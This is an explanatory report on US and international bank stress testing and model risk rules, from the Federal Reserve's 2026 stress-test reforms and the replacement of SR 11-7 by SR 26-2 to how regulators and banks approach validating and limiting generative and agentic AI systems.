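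A test can also estimate losses reasonably well and still miss a failure. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test of July 2011, but the Belgian and French governments had to rescue it that October. It had run short of funding, which a test of capital doesn't measure.

### The pandemic as a test of the test

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario in which unemployment reached 10%. By April the actual rate was close to 15%. The Federal Reserve then ran three harsher scenarios, with peak unemployment between 15.6% and 19.5%. It projected that banks would lose $560 billion to $700 billion on loans and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12% to between 7.7% and 9.5%. The ratio instead rose to about 13% by the end of the year.

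The comparison is an unfair test of whether the models were far too pessimistic. Congress sent large sums to households and companies, and the extra scenarios did not include the effects of those payments. Many lenders also let borrowers postpone payments, and the Federal Reserve restricted dividends and buybacks, which kept capital in the banks. So 2020 provides little evidence about what 15% unemployment would do without such help, though it provides some evidence that the answer depends heavily on what governments do.

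It also made the 2020 data hard for modellers to use. A model refitted with 2020 included will tend to show that unemployment has little effect on defaults, but leaving 2020 out assumes that governments won't respond the same way again. Neither choice is obviously right, and modellers can't decide between them by checking which fits past data better.

### What the GAO found in 2016

The most thorough outside criticism of how the Federal Reserve manages its own model risk came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016). The GAO found that the Federal Reserve focused on the risk in individual models and paid too little attention to the system they form together. It recommended that the Federal Reserve document how the models interact, test how sensitive the final capital ratios are to its main assumptions,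 and tell its board how uncertain those ratios are.

This matters a great deal for a figure that is a small difference between large ones. Suppose the example's projections could be wrong by $4 billion for loan losses, $3 billion for revenue and $2 billion for trading losses. If the errors are independent, they combine to about $5.4 billion (the square root of 4² + 3² + 2²), or 1.1 percentage points of the capital ratio. If all three make the projection too optimistic, as they might in a crisis, they total $9 billion, or 1.8 points, compared with a projected fall of only 2.6 points. A validator could approve each model separately and still have little idea how far to trust the combined result.

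Five years earlier, the Federal Reserve had asked banks in SR 11-7 to consider the combined risk across all their models, and the GAO was now asking the Federal Reserve to do the same for its own.

### The lawsuit and the new rules

Banks had complained for years that they couldn't see how the Federal Reserve reached its stress-test results. When the GAO returned to the subject, it interviewed representatives of 12 banks (GAO, 2024). They generally thought the tests had improved since 2017, but some still wanted more information and more time to meet new requirements. Federal Reserve officials replied that they had to balance transparency against the risk of making the tests less effective.

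The Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024) announced on 23 December 2024 that the board would seek comment on major changes to its stress tests. A group of banking and business associations sued the next day. According to Banking Exchange's *Banking Associations Call for Greater Transparency in Fed’s Stress Testing Framework*, they argued that the secrecy of the stress-test models breached the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires US agencies to let the public comment on binding rules. They said the public should be able to comment on a model that determines how much capital a bank must hold.

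Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, largely agreed. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) set out the detailed plan in October 2025. The board published its models for comment and proposed to ask for comment on the scenarios every year. It would also consult the public before any "material" model change. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the proposal would treat a change as material if it moved any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points ($1 billion for the bank in the example), or the average by at least 0.1 points.

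The Federal Reserve ran the 2026 stress test while it considered the public comments, but did not use the results to set capital requirements. It kept the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflect public feedback (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The fullest news account, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, is in Chinese and reports that the rules largely follow the 2025 proposals. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the buffer will be based on the average result of a bank's last two tests.

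The second market shock is an improvement because it is harder to arrange a portfolio that looks safe under both, though two shocks are still very few. For example, a bank positioned to gain when interest rates fall may look safe under one shock but suffer badly under another in which they rise.

### Averaging makes the result steadier, not more accurate

The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, without materially changing their overall level. A simple calculation gives the same figure. This year's two-year average and last year's both include last year's test, so the requirement changes by half the difference between the newest test and the one two years earlier. If results vary around a stable level, that is about half the change a bank would see under the old method.

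Banks can plan more easily with steadier requirements, and some of the past movement was probably noise. But averaging doesn't correct an error that both tests share. If the revenue model overstates revenue by $5 billion every year, the average will too.

Averaging also slows the response when risk really rises. Suppose the example bank's projected fall jumps from 2.6 to 4.6 points and stays there. Under the old method, its buffer would rise by two points after the first test. With averaging, it rises by one point that year and another the next, so in the meantime the bank's requirement is $5 billion lower. The Levy Economics Institute makes this objection, but also notes that averaging would make today's requirements slightly stricter because projected falls have been shrinking.

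### Barr's case against the rules

Barr cast the only vote against the final rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. He has argued that banks will adjust their business to a published model and copy it instead of developing their own, and that the test will stop changing.

A bank can exploit a published model without breaking any rule. It can make loans that look safe on the characteristics the model uses but are risky in other ways, much as subprime lenders made loans that looked safe on the characteristics investors could see.

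In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams accept that secrecy deters this kind of behaviour, but show that it can also discourage banks from worthwhile lending because they fear the hidden model will penalise it. Whether the benefit of secrecy outweighs this cost depends on the circumstances.

Secrecy may also have protected less than its defenders thought. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could have made a good guess at its next result without seeing the model's equations. Glasserman and Tangirala thought the remedy was more varied scenarios. Barr can fairly reply that a bank which can predict its total loss still doesn't know for which loans the model's estimates are wrong, and would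 need to know that to exploit the model.

The timing of the test limits one form of gaming. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, raised the possibility that banks would adjust their balance sheets to scenarios published in advance. Under the October 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve would measure banks' positions on 30 September and publish the scenarios by 15 October. A bank couldn't rearrange its loans after seeing that year's recession scenario, though it could still prepare for a model that stays the same from year to year.

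Copying the published model is a bigger problem for validation. When a bank's model and the Federal Reserve's give different results for the same loans, each side has a reason to look for a mistake. If banks adopt the Federal Reserve's model, the results will match, but both may be wrong. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in 2019 that fuller disclosure could lead to this uniformity, while arguing that more detail would make the test more credible.

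### Which side does the evidence support on validation?

The evidence supports Bowman on publishing the models and Barr on requiring public comment before changing them.

Outsiders can't properly validate a model they can't run. Frame and colleagues could show why OFHEO's test had failed because OFHEO had published every coefficient. Publication has already helped the Federal Reserve somewhat too. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) mentions that the 2026 methodology corrected an error in the published model documents, although it isn't clear that an outsider found it. Industry groups led by SIFMA (2026), a trade body for securities firms, asked that each bank receive details of its own results every year. That would help banks catch mistakes in the data as well as the models.

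But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the important errors in time. Frame and colleagues published their analysis seven years after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed. The people with the most expertise and money to study the Federal Reserve's models work for banks, which have an incentive to report errors that make their capital requirements too high and to keep quiet about those that make them too low. Others can comment, as Kelleher (2026) did for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, but they lack the banks' data and staff.

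The first round of public comments on scenarios is consistent with this concern but does not prove it. Between the proposed and final 2026 scenarios, the Federal Reserve reduced some market shocks, including the one to oil prices. PwC reports that the Fed did so to make the shocks more consistent and plausible, and that the recession's overall severity stayed much the same. The changes may well have been good corrections.

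The requirement to consult before each material change is harder to defend as a way of making the models accurate. OFHEO's experience suggests that a regulator that must follow a public procedure for every important correction may stop making corrections. The Federal Reserve may avoid this because it plans to consult on a yearly cycle and has far more staff. But the proposed thresholds are low compared with the likely errors, and the larger a mistake is, the more certain it is that the fix will have to wait for comments. Fixing a $5 billion mistake in the example bank's revenue would change its capital ratio by one percentage point, five times the threshold.

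For validation alone, the Federal Reserve could publish its models after each test, invite criticism and remain free to correct them at once. The banks argue that this is legally insufficient when a model sets binding requirements. They may be right about the law, but their argument concerns fair procedure, not the quality of the estimates. In SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency*, the industry complained that even the proposed framework left the Federal Reserve "inordinate discretion". The Federal Reserve needs some discretion to include dangers that the previous year's test left out.

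Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, would avoid the dispute by no longer using the test to set capital. He wants supervisors to use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them fix problems, according to 鲍's report. Supervisors could then try strange scenarios, change a faulty model quickly and admit how uncertain the results are. But they would have to persuade or order each bank to act, and at Silicon Valley Bank they identified weaknesses for years without getting them fixed in time.

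## What do model risk rules ask of banks today, and do they cover AI?

On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that bank examiners had relied on for fifteen years, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, which wrote the new guidance together, ask banks for less testing than before, expect the guidance to matter mainly to larger banks, and exclude generative AI from it.

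### Testing in 2011 and in 2026

In 2011 regulators asked banks to test their models with extreme inputs, though they were vague about how extreme. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC write only that testing "may include" a range of activities. Their examples are out-of-sample tests, out-of-time tests (which use data from a different period than the developers used), comparisons of different assumptions and methods, and checks on the data.

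| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme inputs | Banks should try them to find where a model stops working | Not mentioned |
| Scenarios beyond ordinary expectations | Banks should include them in testing | Not mentioned |
| Calm periods | Validation matters then, because loss estimates can become too optimistic | Not mentioned |
| Comparing forecasts with results | Backtest on an unused period; holdout tests are no substitute | Many forms are possible, including tests done during development |
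| VaR exceptions | Look for clusters and check other percentiles | Not mentioned |
| Adjusted models | Compare the old and new versions with actual results | Not mentioned |
| Reviewing each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Known limits of a model | Monitor whether conditions are approaching them | Monitoring "may also include" assessing them |

The word "stress" doesn't appear in SR 26-2. The agencies name only two tests on new data, out-of-sample and out-of-time. The VaR model fitted to a thousand calm days could pass both and still fail as soon as volatility jumped.

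The new wording also changes backtesting by letting a bank count tests from the development stage as its comparison with real outcomes. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept this in 2011. If a mortgage model was built during a boom, that comparison might not include a bad year.

The agencies also now accept "an urgent business need" as a reason to use a model before the bank has finished validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider controls such as a cap on its use. In 2011 their example of such a reason was a lack of data, which a bank can't always fix. Urgency is a weaker excuse, and JPMorgan's reviewers were in a hurry when they approved the VaR model that understated the London Whale's risk.

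SR 26-2 still gives validators grounds to test a model under crash conditions. The agencies write that sound validation identifies a model's limitations, that monitoring should take account of changing markets, and that several models may fail together because they share an assumption. They also kept the principle of "effective challenge", under which challengers need enough standing to get a model changed. The agencies withdrew SR 11-7 but left in place their 2012 guidance on stress testing, which warns that relationships may change under stress.

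But when a trading desk refuses to pay for a test of extreme inputs, validators can no longer point to a sentence that calls for it. They have to persuade the desk, or its managers, that the test follows from a general principle. This may make no difference at a bank with a strong risk department, but it would have been another disadvantage for validators at Credit Suisse in 2020, where the business side kept winning such arguments.

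### Fewer models and fewer banks

The agencies now count a method as a model only if it is complex and rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. They exclude simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A committee's guess run through a simple formula counted as a model in 2011 but probably doesn't now. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count because it used statistical theory, even though staff ran it in spreadsheets. In 2011, regulators warned that spreadsheets and other user-built tools were particularly prone to model risk, but the agencies left that warning out of the current guidance.

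Regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that is unusual for a community bank. Under SR 11-7, only the FDIC set a size threshold, at $1 billion.

For the banks it covers, SR 26-2 ties the scrutiny a model gets to its "materiality", which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business its output affects. A model that helps set capital matters more than one that forecasts demand for branch staff. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list and watch for changes that would make it material.

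The agencies suggest portfolio size as one measure of exposure, which is a good choice because it doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. UBS's models showed almost no risk in its $50 billion of super senior slices, so they would have ranked near the bottom by predicted losses but near the top by size. But banks can choose another measure, and a small position can grow quickly. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion when Archegos defaulted, less than two years after the bank cut the margin on Archegos's swaps.

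### When can an examiner still object?

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice. Under the final rule described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies can take enforcement action over such a practice only if they show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudence. They must also show that the practice has already done material harm to the bank or, if it continues, is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

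The standard is lower for a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank is expected to fix. Examiners can issue one if they could reasonably expect the harm under current or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, or if the bank has violated banking law. For anything less serious, they can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not show to its board. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

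These standards are hard to apply to models that nobody has tested under severe conditions. If a crash that would break a bank's model has a 5% chance of happening each year, harm isn't likely this year or next. If the bank keeps using the model for 14 years, the chance rises to just over half. Whether harm counts as likely therefore depends heavily on how long examiners take "if continued" to mean. They would also have to estimate the probability of a rare event, usually without enough data to do so.

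The "reasonably foreseeable" standard is easier to satisfy. In 2005, an examiner could have cited OFHEO's published scenario to object to a mortgage model that assumed ever-rising house prices, though a reasonable judge might still have sided with the bank. Silicon Valley Bank would have been a simpler case, because it breached its own limits under a moderate rise in interest rates.

The withdrawal of SR 11-7 also makes the other half of each standard harder to prove. An examiner has to show that the bank departed from generally accepted prudence, and for fifteen years SR 11-7 was the obvious document to cite. But a smaller harm is enough for the OCC to formally criticize a riskier bank, so the largest trading banks should find it harder than others to escape criticism.

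The OCC justifies the rule by saying that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. That is a fair criticism of supervision that produces little more than tidy files. But if a model would fail only in a crisis that hasn't happened yet, a missing test may be the only problem an examiner can find in advance, and a bank can easily call that a process concern. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the higher bar, arguing that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

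### Was the old guidance too expensive?

The Federal Reserve attributed the new guidance to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling since 2011. The OCC presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people thought SR 11-7 was too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Sullivan & Cromwell describe the change as a move towards flexible principles.

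The best argument for the change is that it would save staff time. If a bank has 600 models and each takes a validator one week a year to review, the work occupies about 13 full-time people. If only 60 of the models could cause a serious loss, nearly 12 of those people spend the year on the other 540. Reviewing the minor models every three years would free about eight people, who could test the important ones much harder.

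In their 2011 guidance, regulators allowed an annual review that simply confirmed earlier validation work, and they told banks to match their effort to a model's importance. But banks and examiners seem to have read the guidance more strictly. In 2025 the OCC had to issue a bulletin telling community banks that they did not need to validate models every year, as it recalled when it announced the replacement guidance. The stricter reading probably led some banks to do pointless work.

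The cost argument justifies dropping the annual review and exempting small banks, but it is a much weaker reason for dropping the tests of extreme conditions. If each of those 60 important models needed a full week of such tests, one person could finish them all in a little over a year. The agencies could have kept the request for only the material models, and their stated reasons don't explain why they removed it.

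Supervisors who visited banks in 2007 found that several had run stress tests on data from calm years, even though those banks had statisticians. A short statement of principles can't list every useful test, and good validators don't need reminding, but these findings suggest that some banks need the reminder.

There is also some doubt about how voluntary either document is. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the GAO concluded SR 11-7 was legally a rule, despite being called guidance. The opinion piece predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their models, on grounds of safety and soundness. If so, banks will still have to do much of the work, but with less idea of what would satisfy an examiner.

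### The UK, Canada and the euro area

British regulators were extending their rules in the same month. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, is meant to make banks treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to set their capital. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from a weak model.

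SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. The PRA (2023) told banks to assess themselves against the principles before then, plan how to fix any shortcomings, and update the assessment at least once a year. The assessment covers a bank's whole approach to model risk, so it takes much less work than reviewing every model. It also gives supervisors a regular account of what the bank thinks is wrong.

In April 2026 the PRA required UK banks that use internal models to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 as well. Until then, banks could hold those models to an older, separate standard. The change also covers the models behind a bank's own assessment of how much capital it needs. Vivian Lagan of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton writes in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that the change looked like a minor administrative update but closed a gap that had existed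 since 2023. A model that projects losses in a deep recession is based on data from very few recessions, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as one that estimates defaults in an ordinary year.

The ECB's guide to internal models, last revised in July 2025, covers only the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements. For those models, it is much stronger than the US guidance because binding law backs it and the ECB can order a bank to change a model, as it did in its review of 65 banks. The law also builds stress into one of the main inputs, the estimated loss on a loan after default. A bank must use a figure suited to an economic downturn if that is higher than the long-run average. For example, a lender that recovers 75% on average but only 60% in a downturn must assume a 40% loss rather than 25%. A bank with no severe downturn in its records has to borrow data or make an assumption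 to produce this figure.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, published a new version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. OSFI wants each institution to rate its models by risk and to match its effort to the rating. The US agencies also want effort to be proportionate to risk.

### Which kinds of AI does SR 26-2 cover?

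A machine learning model that predicts mortgage defaults, such as a random forest, is a statistical model, and SR 26-2 covers it if it is complex enough. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as sending a payment or closing an account. They describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls.

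The boundary gives banks an incentive to use models that are harder to validate. Suppose a bank predicts defaults with a conventional formula that uses income and credit history, and its validators apply SR 26-2. The bank then replaces the formula with a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and outputs a probability of default. The bank uses that probability to make the same loans, but the new system falls outside the guidance. It is also harder to validate, because nobody can write down how it gets from the statements to the probability.

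When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Critics thought it was dangerous to leave the gap open in the meantime. The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models poorly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful projects. It praises the OCC for removing that framework but criticises the agency for putting nothing in its place. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks remain responsible for these risks even if the guidance leaves them out.

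By June, examiners were raising AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to Quartz (2026). They paid particular attention to whether AI tools were using information the tools were not authorized to see.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The title follows a presidential order that renamed the technology. The new term includes everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, so it covers an ordinary machine-learning credit score. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative or agentic systems, and directs examiners to SR 26-2's principles for other AI.

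The OCC doesn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. A faulty AI lending system creates credit risk, and the bank should manage it as such. Controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would exclude the basic agent because its rules have no theory behind them, so the OCC's framework is better on this point.

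According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some model risk principles useful for generative and agentic systems. But it thinks banks may need to adapt how much, how often and how independently they validate these systems, because they may change quickly, depend on an outside supplier, and give different answers to the same question.

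A validator learns little from a single test of a system whose answers to the same question vary. If the system gets a question wrong 1% of the time, a validator who asks it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no error. She needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 30,000 if the error occurs once in 10,000 attempts. This is still much easier than testing VaR in a crash, because she can run 30,000 attempts quickly but can't create crashes to test VaR against. However, the attempts cover only the questions she thought to ask, and she has to repeat them whenever the supplier updates the system.

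The OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An AI agent that handles 10,000 payments a day and gets one wrong has a success rate of 99.99%, whether the mistake costs $50 or $50 million. Exception counts also leave out the size of a loss. The OCC thus reminds examiners of AI systems about rare, severe outcomes, but the agencies' guidance on ordinary risk models no longer includes such a reminder.

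The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. The OCC treats testing as part of "assurance", meaning evidence that controls keep working, so it expects testing to continue after a system goes live.

Nearly all of this is qualified with "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster note that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. It partly addresses the complaint that regulators had left a gap, since banks now know what OCC examiners may ask about. But banks still don't know which answers would be good enough, and the framework is for OCC examiners, not those at the Federal Reserve or FDIC.

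### Is ordinary model validation enough for AI?

Most British firms seem to think the existing model risk rules cover AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on three meetings, with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. Participants supported the existing rules as they apply to AI and said broad principles left them room to innovate. In an April 2026 letter to the finance minister, Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank officials, wrote that most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. They also recorded support for the view that risk management has to develop as firms use more complex AI.

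This is weak evidence that the current rules are adequate, because firms have an interest in avoiding new ones. It is better evidence that SS1/23 hasn't stopped them from using AI, which was the main complaint about SR 11-7 in the US. One reason may be that the UK definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, such as text, so British banks didn't have to guess whether it covered language models. The PRA also discussed AI with the chief risk officers of large firms in October 2025. Its slides for the *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describe SS1/23 as a framework for all types of model.

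Canada's new guideline includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The ECB added a section on machine learning in its July 2025 revision. It asks that banks be able to explain these models adequately and that the models' performance justify their complexity. These conditions are sensible for models that calculate capital, where a small gain in accuracy on ordinary loans may come with unpredictable behaviour on unusual ones. They don't apply to a bank's customer-service agent, which doesn't calculate capital.

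Some people who work with the newest systems are less confident. Jakubowski's *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026) reports industry participants' view that generative and agentic systems are straining traditional validation. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of whether SS1/23 applies to the parts of a system, including its prompts (the instructions it receives) and the component that fetches documents. A bank can change either of these within a few minutes, and the system may then behave differently even though the underlying model is the same. Approving the model therefore covers only part of the system that customers use.

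Members of the consortium also thought it might become harder to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves each output before the bank acts on it. If an employee can properly check 200 decisions a day and an agent makes 10,000, the bank needs 50 checkers, which may cancel the savings from using the agent. The alternative in the OCC's framework is a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. That works for errors that build up slowly but is little help against a single large mistaken payment that leaves the bank in a second.

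The critics are right that the usual routine doesn't fit these systems. Validators normally examine a fixed model, compare its output with actual results, and review it again a year or more later. But the broader principles carry over well. Someone independent should look for the conditions in which the system fails, the bank should limit its use outside tested conditions, and whoever finds a fault needs enough authority to get it fixed.

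Hard limits can also replace some of the testing of AI agents. If a payment agent can send at most $10,000 at a time and make at most 100 payments a day, it can't lose more than $1 million in a day, however badly it behaves, and the bank doesn't have to estimate its error rate to know that. The limits have to be set in the payment system, where the agent can't change them. The bank also has to add up the limits of all its agents, because a bad update from one supplier could make them fail on the same day.
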